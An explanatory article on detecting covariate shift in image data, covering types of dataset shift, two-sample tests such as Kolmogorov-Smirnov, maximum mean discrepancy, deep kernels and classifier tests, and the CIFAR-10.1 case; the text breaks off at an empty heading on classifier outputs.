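# Detecting covariate shift in image data

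## What covariate shift is and why image classifiers fail under it

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that a machine-learning system receives, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, give the example of an image recognition system that learned from pictures taken on sunny days and may work poorly on cloudy ones. A car photographed under a grey sky should still be labelled a car.

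The people who run a classifier rarely have correct labels for the new images, so they usually cannot count its mistakes. Shift detection methods instead compare the new images (the test set) with images from the time of training (the reference set).

Write x for an image and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x,y), which gives how often each image and label occur together, splits into two factors:

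p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each kind of image occurs. The second, p(y|x), is the probability of each label given the image. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes between training and use, but p(y|x) stays the same.

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira thought of the phrase "covariate shift" while looking for a title for *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Statisticians already knew the phenomenon as a special case of selection bias, the distortion that arises when a sample does not represent its population. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, collected work on covariate shift and classed it as a type of dataset shift, meaning any change in p(x,y) between training and use. In that volume, Shimodaira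 recalls that a listener at a Tokyo workshop asked why it was called covariate shift, which led him to conclude that the name had failed to convey its context.

### Four ways the data can change

A vision model trained on daytime images undergoes covariate shift when it is deployed at night, an example given in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025). The review lists some ordinary causes: a camera starts to blur, fog exceeds what the designers planned for, or the training set under-represents scenes that were too dangerous or expensive to photograph. Sometimes the owner moves the system to a new place, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

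In label shift, also called prevalence shift, the class proportions p(y) change while how each class looks, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into healthy and pneumonia. In winter, a larger share of the X-rays show pneumonia, but diseased lungs look the same as they did in summer.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the correct label for a given image changes. If an insurer decides that a cracked wall now counts as "damage", an existing photograph of a cracked wall needs a new label even though the image is the same.

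Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to classes that were absent from training. Hodge and colleagues mention a sign detector built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The detector cannot label the sign correctly because none of its classes match it.

These types of shift can overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y), so label shift can change the correct probabilities for an ambiguous image. For example, a faint shadow on an X-ray might be three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in healthy patients. The probability of pneumonia given that image is 25% if 10% of patients have pneumonia, and 67% if 40% do. When an image admits only one label, the probability of that label is 1 regardless of prevalence. If all images are like that, label shift also satisfies the definition of covariate shift, and it is more useful to ask whether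 the appearance of each class has changed.

In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey describes "domain shift", in which the scene stays the same but the process that turns it into numbers changes, as with new lighting or a camera with a different brightness curve. The label still depends on the scene in the same way, but its relation to the recorded pixel values may have changed. Much of what image researchers call covariate shift is domain shift. The term "covariate shift" is accurate as long as a given picture would still receive the same label. This is usually a fair assumption for photographs of recognisable things, but a less safe one for measurements whose meaning depends on exact intensities.

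Authors also disagree about which shifts count as semantic. Hodge and colleagues classify label shift and concept shift as "semantic shifts", while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the appearance of new classes as a form of covariate shift.

### Why a model fails when the right answers have not changed

If p(y|x) stays the same, a model of it need not, in principle, get worse. Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a model that had captured the true relation would need no correction.

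Real models only approximate the true relation between inputs and labels, and they do so best where the training data lay. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to points along a curve. The line runs close to the points as a whole, but a different line would fit much better in the region where the new inputs fall. Shimodaira showed that, with large samples, ordinary unweighted fitting is best if the model can express the true relation. If the model is too simple to do so, it is best to weight each training example by the density ratio, which is how much likelier its input is under the new distribution than under the old one.

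A large neural network is more flexible than a straight line, but this removes only part of the problem because the network still has to learn from finite data. Shai Ben-David, another contributor to the 2009 volume, points out that the same input will hardly ever occur in both the training and the test sample. The assumption that p(y|x) is unchanged therefore puts almost no constraint on the test labels by itself. In his extreme case, every training label is 1 and every test label is 0. A single fixed labelling rule can produce both samples if they come from different regions, and nothing learned in the first region helps in the second. Transfer requires a further assumption about how the rule behaves between regions, and a network's built-in assumptions may be wrong for cloudy scenes without reducing its accuracy on sunny ones.

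A classifier can also fail because it relies on cues that are missing from the new images. In sunny photographs, a car has a sharp, dark shadow beneath it. A network that partly relies on this shadow will do well on sunny images, so training on them won't correct the reliance. Under cloud, the shadow disappears and the network loses some of the evidence it used to recognize the car.

Amir Globerson and colleagues report an experiment of this kind in the same volume. They trained linear classifiers to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 50 training images per digit, then randomly deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in the test images without changing the labels. An ordinary classifier lost more accuracy than one trained to withstand the removal of its most important pixels, which suggests that the ordinary one relied too heavily on a few informative pixels. The researchers tuned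 both methods on images with the same kind of deletion, which a real operator would not have.

### How a change of mix becomes a loss of accuracy

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of sunny images and 70% of cloudy ones. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of weather is. On a validation set that is 95% sunny and 5% cloudy it scores

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.966

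or 96.6%. Now let it run through a season in which 40% of the images are sunny and 60% cloudy:

0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.812

The error rate has risen from 3.4% to 18.8%, although the model and its accuracy within each kind of weather haven't changed. The weakness was there from the start, but it would have been easy to miss in a validation set of 1,000 images, where it would have accounted for about 15 of the 34 errors.

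The same arithmetic shows that a shift does not always lower accuracy. If the classifier had also been right on 98% of cloudy images, the change of season would not have lowered its accuracy. Even with 70% accuracy on cloudy images, its overall accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 98% if the images had all become sunny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk from AI, makes the general point that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish failure.

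Poor performance under covariate shift is dangerous because it may go unnoticed, which is why AI safety researchers took up the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, has a section on "distributional change", which warns that a system facing unfamiliar data may perform badly and also wrongly report that it is performing well. Amodei and colleagues had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which made errors on noisy ones with high confidence. A medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that the case never reaches a human reviewer, and a safety check that depends on a trained model could fail silently. They therefore want models that often perform well on the new distribution and recognise when they are performing badly. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented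 the agenda as an attempt to ground a largely speculative debate in real machine-learning research.

### What unlabelled images can reveal

New images arrive without labels, so they carry direct evidence about p(x) but none about p(y|x). Comparing old and new images can therefore reveal a change in p(x), but it can reveal a change in p(y|x) only if p(x) happens to change too. The insurer's cracked walls, for example, look the same before and after the new policy. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) states that if the labelling rule changes but the images stay the same, no test based only on unlabelled images has any information about the change.

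Nobody can confirm covariate shift from images alone, because the definition also requires that p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, stay unchanged, and checking this requires labels. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this assumption "untestable" and describes that as particularly worrying for safety, since methods that rely on it can fail without warning.

Detecting a change in p(x) is not enough to determine its cause. The distribution of images is a sum over classes, p(x) = Σ p(x|y)p(y), so it generally changes when the class proportions do, and it also changes when new classes appear. An alarm on a hospital's chest X-rays in January could be caused by a new scanner, a wave of pneumonia or a disease missing from the training set.

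The distinction affects the choice of remedy. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting the training data and related techniques can often partly correct for changes in p(x) or p(y), but neither standard transfer learning nor conventional domain adaptation can guarantee that a model will transfer under concept shift. Storkey advises getting some labels from the new setting, because even a few provide a lot of information about the shift. He considers it negligent to deploy a model without checking it in its intended environment.

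### The vocabulary of testing

Any two batches of photographs differ a little by chance. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be due to chance. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem in its usual form. One set of images comes from a distribution P₀ and another from a distribution P₁. The null hypothesis is that P₀ = P₁, and the alternative is that they differ. A two-sample test decides between these hypotheses using the two sets of samples.

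A simpler case is enough to introduce the terms. Suppose a weather log shows which images are cloudy, the established share is 5%, and 12 of the latest 100 images are cloudy. If the null hypothesis were true, a batch would contain 12 or more cloudy images about 0.4% of the time. That figure is the p-value: the probability, if nothing has changed, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is not the probability that nothing has changed, a common misreading.)

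Before looking at the data, the operator chooses a significance level, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Here that means raising an alarm at 10 or more cloudy images. The false alarm rate is how often the test reports a shift when there is none, and in this example it is 2.8%. It is below 5% because the number of cloudy images must be whole, and lowering the threshold to 9 would raise the rate above 5%.

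Power, or the detection rate, is how often the test reports a shift when there is one. It depends on the size of the shift. If the true share of cloudy images has doubled to 10%, this test raises an alarm in about 55% of batches, and if the share has reached 20%, in more than 99%. When power against a change is only 55%, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the change has not happened.

Reducing false alarms also reduces power. With a significance level of 1%, the alarm would need 12 cloudy images, and the power to detect a doubling would drop to about 30%. But Khattak, Subrasi and colleagues (2023), in *MLHOps*, a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, warn that hospital early-warning systems with a high false alarm rate can produce alarm fatigue, and possibly worse outcomes for patients. Larger batches increase power without raising the false alarm rate. With 1,000 images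 instead of 100, a test at the 5% level would detect the doubling almost every time. Larger batches would also make trivial differences statistically significant, which is one reason judging harm takes separate methods.

All of these terms apply to a batch of images. Judging a single image is a different task, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and the two can give different results. If 5% of a classifier's training images were cloudy, a detector that scores images one at a time may pass every picture in a batch where 60% are cloudy, because only the proportion of cloudy images has changed. Conversely, a photograph taken with a thumb over the lens is unfamiliar and may deserve rejection, but one such photograph among ten thousand normal images is not a sign that the distribution has shifted.

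## Statistical tests for whether two sets of images differ

The test on the weather log used only one fact about each image, whether it was cloudy. Operators rarely know in advance which fact to record. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a two-sample test for images has to reduce all of them to a single number for the batch. How the test computes that number determines which changes it can detect.

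### One number at a time: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test dates from the 1930s and compares two samples of a single numerical variable. To use it on images, an operator runs each image through a network that turns it into a short list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and then applies the test to each number, or dimension, separately.

For one dimension, let F_ref(t) be the share of reference images whose number is at most t, and F_test(t) the same share among the test images. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

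D = max over t of |F_ref(t) − F_test(t)|

If 30% of the reference images and 60% of the test images fall below some value, D is at least 0.30.

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would together raise a false alarm about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which leaves 0.05/10 = 0.005 for each dimension. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%. (Repeating a test every day creates a similar problem over time, which needs other remedies.) With n images a side and a level of α per dimension, the test reports a shift when, approximately,

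D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(2/n)

For α = 0.005, the first factor is 1.73, so the gap must exceed about 0.245 to be significant with 100 images in each set, and about 0.077 with 1,000. The test outputs a gap and a p-value for each dimension, and the operator raises an alarm if any p-value is below 0.005.

The correction raises the required gap only modestly, even with many dimensions. Testing all 3,072 pixel values of a small picture would lower the level for each to about 0.000016, but the gap required with 100 images would rise only to about 0.34. The correction is too strict when the dimensions are redundant. If all ten were copies of one number, the true false alarm rate would be 0.5%, and the test would lose power unnecessarily.

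A more serious weakness is that the KS test compares each dimension separately, so it misses changes in how dimensions combine. For example, one number might record whether the road is wet and another whether the sky is dark. In the reference set, half the images show wet roads under dark skies and half show dry roads under bright skies. In the test set, half show wet roads under bright skies and half show dry roads under dark skies. Each number still takes each of its values half the time, so the test can't detect the shift, even though no combination in the test set occurs in the reference set.

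Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) note in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that the classical tests are efficient only on one-dimensional data, where they can be very good. In their experiments, the Kuiper test, a variant of KS, was better than the kernel and neural-network tests at telling samples from a normal distribution apart from samples from the similar-looking Student's t-distribution.

### Similarities between pairs: maximum mean discrepancy

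Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole images, or whole representations, instead of separate numbers. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x,x′) that gives the similarity of two images. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²)

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

If two sets come from the same distribution, an image should be as similar, on average, to images in the other set as to images in its own. MMD measures the departure from this:

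MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ are two independent reference images, and y and y′ are two independent test images. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle MMD can detect any difference, including the swapped skies and roads.

Four numbers are enough to work through an example by hand. Let the reference set be {0, 1} and the test set {2, 3}, with γ = 1. The similarity within each set is exp(−1) = 0.368. The four similarities between the sets are exp(−4), exp(−9), exp(−1) and exp(−4), which average 0.101. So

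MMD² = 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.53

This is the unbiased estimate, which leaves out the similarity of each point to itself. Including those similarities would give 1.17. The difference matters little for testing. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) reports no perceptible difference in power between the two versions.

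A permutation test can show whether 0.53 is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "test" are arbitrary, and every split of the same images into groups of the original sizes is equally likely. The test pools the images, splits them at random into two groups of those sizes, recomputes MMD², and repeats this many times. The p-value is the fraction of splits, including the original, that give a value at least as large as the original one.

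Four points can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways. Swapping the labels does not change MMD², so only three values occur, each of them twice:

| Split | MMD² |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.53 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.02 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.52 |

The unbiased estimate can be negative, although the true MMD² cannot. Two of the six splits reach 0.53, so the p-value is 1/3. This is the lowest p-value possible with two points in each sample, however far apart the samples are, so {0, 1} against {1000, 1001} would also give 1/3. Each sample needs at least four points for the p-value to fall below 5%. With four, there are 70 possible splits, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 2.9%.

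In a permutation test on two sets of 100 images, there are about 9 × 10^58 ways to split the pooled images, so researchers draw a few hundred splits at random. The test keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size and any kernel fixed in advance. This is a large part of its appeal, since image distributions follow no convenient formula.

One practical weakness of the test is computing time, since it compares every image with every other, and two sets of 1,000 images make about two million pairs. *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (2025) describes a version that averages over a chosen subset of pairs and replaces the reshuffling with a formula. On photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, this version ran about 1,000 times faster than the same statistic with reshuffling, with no evidence of lost power. The two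 samples in that trial contained different classes of object, so the result is little evidence of how well the test detects subtle shifts.

The other weakness is that the test depends on the choice of bandwidth, γ. If γ is too small, the test treats each image as similar only to itself, and if it is too large, it treats all images as alike. The usual rule, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between pairs of images. Reddi and colleagues point out that no theory explains when this is a good choice. In their experiments, the heuristic gave the highest power for one pair of distributions but was far from the highest for another.

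### Why power falls in high dimensions

Suppose that two sets of points have d independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and differ only by a shift of 1 in the first coordinate. The squared distance between two points averages 2d if they come from the same set and 2d + 1 if they come from different sets. With one coordinate, these averages are 2 and 3, and the standard deviation of the squared distance within a set is about 3. With 1,000 coordinates, the averages are 2,000 and 2,001, and the standard deviation is about 89. The shift is the same size in both cases, but the 999 added coordinates carry no information about it and add noise to every similarity computed from these distances.

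Reddi and colleagues analysed how MMD behaves in high dimensions. When the median heuristic sets the kernel bandwidth, the true MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data. With a much smaller bandwidth, it shrinks exponentially in d. Their result contradicted a common belief that kernel tests work well in high dimensions, and they traced the belief to two mistakes.

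A test based on MMD² can lose power in high dimensions even though the error in estimating MMD² does not grow with the dimension. The test has to distinguish MMD² from zero, which becomes harder if MMD² shrinks towards zero while the error stays the same. People had previously taken the constant error to mean that the test would not lose power.

The other mistake was in the simulations, where some researchers had shifted the mean by 1 in every coordinate, making the problem easier as the dimension increased. Reddi and colleagues proposed that a fair comparison should hold fixed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. Shifting the mean in only the first coordinate does this, and power then falls as the dimension increases.

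In *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, Santoro and Panaretos (2025) simulated how the number of dimensions affects an MMD test that combines several bandwidths. With 100 points in each sample and two coordinates shifted by 1, the test detected the shift every time in 50 dimensions, 72% of the time in 500, and 35% in 1,500. When the points instead lay on two spheres whose radii differed by 2%, a change that involves every coordinate, the detection rate rose from 10% in 50 dimensions to 88% in 1,500.

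For images, this suggests that a change affecting the whole picture, such as a darker exposure, should be much easier to detect in raw pixels than an unfamiliar object in one corner. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so photographs vary in fewer independent directions than they have pixels, and the loss of power is probably less severe than the pixel count implies. It is still a strong reason to reduce the number of dimensions before testing, though the test can then detect only the shifts that the chosen representation preserves.

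*Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025) replaces the averages in the MMD statistic with quantiles, such as the median. In one experiment, a version of this test lost power more slowly than all the competing tests.

### A kernel trained for power

A Gaussian kernel treats all locations and directions in the image space alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate this limitation using two distributions with clusters in the same nine places. The clusters are all round in one distribution, while in the other each is stretched differently. No single bandwidth suits all nine clusters, so a test with a Gaussian kernel needs many samples to detect the difference.

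Liu and colleagues let a neural network learn the kernel instead. Their deep kernel is

k(x,y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x,y)

where φ is a network that turns an image into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original pixels. The small number ε, between 0 and 1, is a safeguard. It keeps some of the ordinary pixel comparison in the kernel, so that even if training goes badly the true MMD is zero only for identical distributions.

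Training needs a target, and the obvious one, the largest possible MMD, is a poor choice. Multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 but leaves the test unchanged, because all the reshuffled values rise by the same factor. Liu and colleagues start from the power itself. For n images a side it is approximately

power ≈ Φ(√n MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies between samples, and r is the alarm threshold for n times MMD². As n grows, r approaches a constant, the second term shrinks toward zero, and the ratio MMD²/σ determines the power. Training therefore adjusts the network's weights to increase an estimate of this ratio.

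The choice of training target made a large difference in their experiments, which compared 400 real handwritten digits with 400 from an image generator. When they trained the kernel on the ratio, the test detected the difference in 99.6% of trials. With the same kind of kernel, the detection rate was 76% when they trained it to maximise MMD alone and 80% when they trained it to classify images as real or generated.

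The images used for training cannot be reused for the test. A flexible network can separate any two sets of images, even two random halves of one collection, if necessary by memorising which image belongs to which set. MMD² would then be large on those images whether or not the distributions differed. Permuting the labels would not fix this, because the kernel was fitted to the original labels and not to the permuted ones. A valid permutation test on the same images would have to train a new network for every permutation.

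The procedure therefore splits both sets, trains the kernel on one part, freezes it, and runs the ordinary permutation test on the rest. This leaves fewer images for the test. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on power that is highest when the number of training images grows as (N√log N)^¾, where N is the total. According to this bound, the share of images used for training should shrink as the collection grows. The method also needs enough data to train a network, which rules it out for an operator with 50 new images.

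### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

The classifier two-sample test starts from a simple idea: if a model can learn to tell which set an image came from, the sets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe it as follows:

1. Label every reference image 0 and every test image 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a domain classifier on the remainder to predict the label.
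4. Measure its accuracy on the images set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the rate for guessing.

Under the null hypothesis, each held-out prediction independently has a 50% chance of being correct, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution and there is no need to reshuffle the labels.

If the domain classifier is right on 60 of 100 held-out images, the two-sided p-value is 0.057, because a fair coin gives a result at least this far from 50, in either direction, 5.7% of the time. This is just short of significance at the 5% level. With the same accuracy on 1,000 images, or 600 right, the p-value is about 3 in 10 billion.

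Lopez-Paz and Oquab use a one-sided test, which counts only accuracy above 50% as evidence of a difference. This halves the first p-value to 0.028, so the same result now triggers an alarm. The one-sided test makes sense because a classifier that has found a real difference should do better than chance. But the operator has to choose between the one-sided and two-sided tests before seeing the result.

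They also give a formula for power. If the domain classifier's true accuracy is ½ + e and it faces n held-out images,

power ≈ Φ((e√n − z/2)/√(¼ − e²))

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A true accuracy of 60% gives a power of about 64% with 100 held-out images and nearly 100% with 1,000. If the sets are so alike that the best the classifier can manage is 52%, power is about 35% with 1,000 images and 99% with 10,000.

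The formula implies a trade-off because each image can either be used for training, which may raise e, or be held out, which raises n. A large classifier may detect complicated differences that a small one misses, but it needs more training.

A domain classifier's accuracy of 60% is much easier to interpret than an MMD² of 0.53, and the operator can look at the images it classified most confidently. The classifier's outputs also yield density ratios, which help explain what changed. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's trials on photographs of faces with different expressions, a network with only 20 hidden units detected the difference 99.7% of the time with 201 held-out images. An MMD test on all pairs detected it every time.

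The fourth step is weak because accuracy treats a barely correct guess and a near-certain one the same, which discards information. Liu and colleagues showed that the accuracy test is an MMD test with a crude kernel that depends only on whether the classifier puts both images on one particular side of its boundary. With that kernel, the MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and one half. Comparing the classifier's average scores on the two sets keeps more information, and Liu and colleagues usually found this test more powerful.

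### Why trivial differences become significant

For all four tests, power approaches 100% as the samples grow, given a fixed difference that the test can detect at all. Two real collections of photographs almost never have identical distributions. One may contain slightly more afternoon pictures, or a software update may have changed how the camera compresses its files. With enough images, the test will correctly reject the null hypothesis that the distributions are exactly equal, even when the difference is this small.

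With more images, smaller differences become statistically significant. For the KS test with 10 dimensions, the gap must be 0.245 with 100 images a side, but only 0.0024 with a million a side. A domain classifier with 51% accuracy on 100,000 images gives about the same p-value as one with 60% accuracy on 1,000. The p-value alone therefore cannot rank shifts by size, and an operator should read it alongside the gap, the MMD or the accuracy.

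The null hypothesis can also be that the distance between two distributions is within a tolerance, rather than zero, as in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025). The paper measures distance using MMD rescaled by the size of the two sets' average embeddings. With the tolerance set to zero, the method becomes an ordinary two-sample test, which had higher power than plain MMD with each of the four kinds of kernel tried.

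A tolerance above zero stops the alarm from going off merely because the archive has grown. But somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and a harmful shift can produce only a small distance.

### CIFAR-10.1, a hard case

Researchers often try these tests on two image sets that were meant to have the same distribution. One is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The images were chosen from Tiny Images, a larger collection that search engines had returned for some 75,000 keywords. Researchers compared their models on the same 10,000 test images for nearly a decade, which raised the suspicion that the models had overfitted to those images.

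In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set from the same source as the original. They traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword in Tiny Images and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class. The exact mix of keywords matters, because the most common one for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber". One researcher looked through the existing pictures for each keyword and picked about 9,000 similar ones from the unused pictures in Tiny Images. A second researcher removed any that were unclear or broke the original labelling instructions. From the rest, they sampled about 2,000 pictures in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates to produce CIFAR-10.1.

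Every model did worse on CIFAR-10.1, a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set. Widely used networks fell from about 93% accuracy to about 85%. A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, found drops of 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, a similar remake of the larger ImageNet photograph collection.

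Drops this large could not be due to chance, since the margin of error was only about one point. If years of tuning to the old test set had caused them, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least, and the ranking of models barely changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the old and new distributions, which the researchers had worked hard to avoid. On ImageNet, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images, which suggests that small decisions about which images to keep had made the new sets harder.

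CIFAR-10.1 is a hard test for a shift detector because its images look the same as CIFAR-10's to a casual viewer, yet models lose accuracy on them. Recht and colleagues tried to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, but according to Liu and colleagues, it found no significant difference.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues tried again to detect the shift, using 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, at the 5% significance level. The deep kernel detected it in 74% of trials, compared with 53% for a test on a classifier's average scores, 45% for classifier accuracy, and 32% for MMD with a Gaussian kernel. These were the first strong results to show that the images themselves differed, but as a measure of what tests can do, they are now mostly of historical interest.

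Santoro and Panaretos came close to that result, and on their own trials passed it, without training a network. Where MMD compares the average position of each set in the space that a kernel defines, their kernel likelihood-ratio test also compares the spread of each set around that position. It treats the two sets as if they were bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in this space and measures the relative entropy between them. In theory, as the method's smoothing is reduced, this quantity goes to zero if the distributions are equal and to infinity if they differ at all. In practice some smoothing has to stay, because samples are finite, and a permutation test sets the threshold. Their detection rates on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 were:

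| Images a side | Kernel likelihood ratio | Spectrally regularised MMD | MMD with combined bandwidths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21% | 17% | 7% |
| 500 | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| 750 | 61% | 51% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 78% | 29% |

When both samples came from CIFAR-10, the new test raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of trials, so the rates in the table reflect a real difference. But each rate comes from only 75 trials, which is too few to distinguish 82% from 78%. The likelihood-ratio test is also slow. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, and the test repeats this computation for every permutation.

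The shift to CIFAR-10.1 lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by about eight percentage points, but with 250 images from each set, the best of these tests misses it about four times in five (first row of the table).

*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published rates, using a technique borrowed from image generators. The method pairs each reference image X with a test image Y and blends the two in varying proportions. A network sees only the blend and learns to predict the difference Y − X. If both sets come from the same distribution, swapping X and Y changes nothing, so the differences cancel on average and leave nothing to predict, provided the method weights each blending proportion and its reverse equally. The test then checks on held-out pairs whether the predictions match the direction of the actual differences more than chance would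 explain. It obtains a p-value by randomly flipping the signs of the pairs' scores, which takes much less computation than recomputing them.

The two versions of this test detected CIFAR-10.1 in 99.5% and 99.8% of trials. In the same experiment, MMD-FUSE, which combines many kernels without splitting the data, reached 94%, the deep kernel 83%, and the classifier tests 40% to 43%. The ranking is informative, but the detection rates do not apply to other studies. For example, MMD with combined bandwidths reached 86% in this experiment and at most 29% in Santoro and Panaretos's trials. One of the differences between the experiments was that Wang and colleagues resized the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels.

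No single test performs best in every comparison. When Wang and colleagues compared real CIFAR-10 images with images from four generators, the better version of their test ranked first for three of the generators. For the fourth, MMD-FUSE detected the difference in 79% of trials and their test in 60%. *DUAL* (2025) compares five methods on ImageNet against ImageNetV2 and reports the highest power for a test that learns and combines several deliberately different kernels. The zero-flow test came later and was not included.

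An operator with a large archive of reference images and a small batch of new ones can gain statistical power by using the whole archive. Many tests assume samples of equal size, which would require discarding most of it. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) develops the theory of MMD for unequal samples and applies it to the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 and the 2,031 of CIFAR-10.1. The test had more power when it used all the available images, even though nearly all the extra ones came from CIFAR-10.

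## How the representation of the images decides which shifts are found

Converting each image into a short representation protects a test's power but discards information. If the shift lies entirely in the discarded information, no test on the representations can detect it, however many images the operator collects.

### How different images can get the same representation

A representation can hide a shift. Suppose a camera takes images of two pixels and produces (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) equally often, where each number is the brightness of one pixel. Then the lens slips out of focus, and both images become (0.5, 0.5). If the representation is the average brightness, every image, old or new, is represented by 0.5. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) gap and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are both zero, and a domain classifier does no better than chance.

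Contrast, the difference between the two pixels, would reveal the blur because it falls from 0.6 to 0. But it would not reveal a uniform change in brightness. If the camera darkens every pixel by 0.1, the pictures become (0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.1). Their average brightness drops to 0.4, but their contrast is still 0.6.

If the images x have the same distribution in both sets, so do their representations φ(x). A difference in the distribution of the representations therefore always reflects a difference in the distribution of the images. But the images can differ in distribution even when their representations do not, and the test then raises an alarm only as often as it would if nothing had changed, no matter how many images are used.

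In *Failing Loudly*, a widely used comparison of detection methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that an exact coincidence is very unlikely unless somebody engineers it. Arnal and colleagues similarly say of their own method, MAGDiff, that a typical shift in the images will also shift any representation that is not constant, but nothing guarantees by how much.

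The smaller a shift is in the representation, the more images it takes to detect. Suppose a blur lowers average brightness by 0.001, and average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. A comparison of the two means at the 5% level would need about 157,000 images from each dataset to reach 80% power. The shift is still present in the representation, but an operator with 500 images will almost certainly miss it.

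### Compressing the pixels

Raw pixels contain all the information in an image, so they serve as the baseline. Rabanser and colleagues compared them with several ways of reducing an image to 32 numbers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training images vary most and records each image's position along them. For CIFAR-10, 32 components account for roughly 80% of the variance. But variation in the training images is a poor guide to what will change later. If the corner of every training image is black, the components give that corner almost no weight, so a logo that new software prints there will barely alter the image's recorded positions.

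A sparse random projection does not depend on the training images. Each of its outputs is the sum of a few randomly chosen pixel values, some of them negated. The projection is quick to compute and favours no direction in pixel space, but it mixes any local change with unrelated pixels.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses the image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from them. Training minimises the squared error between the original and rebuilt pixels, so the encoder may discard fine detail that contributes little to that error. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder, whose random weights make it a nonlinear version of a random projection.

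### Using the classifier's own outputs

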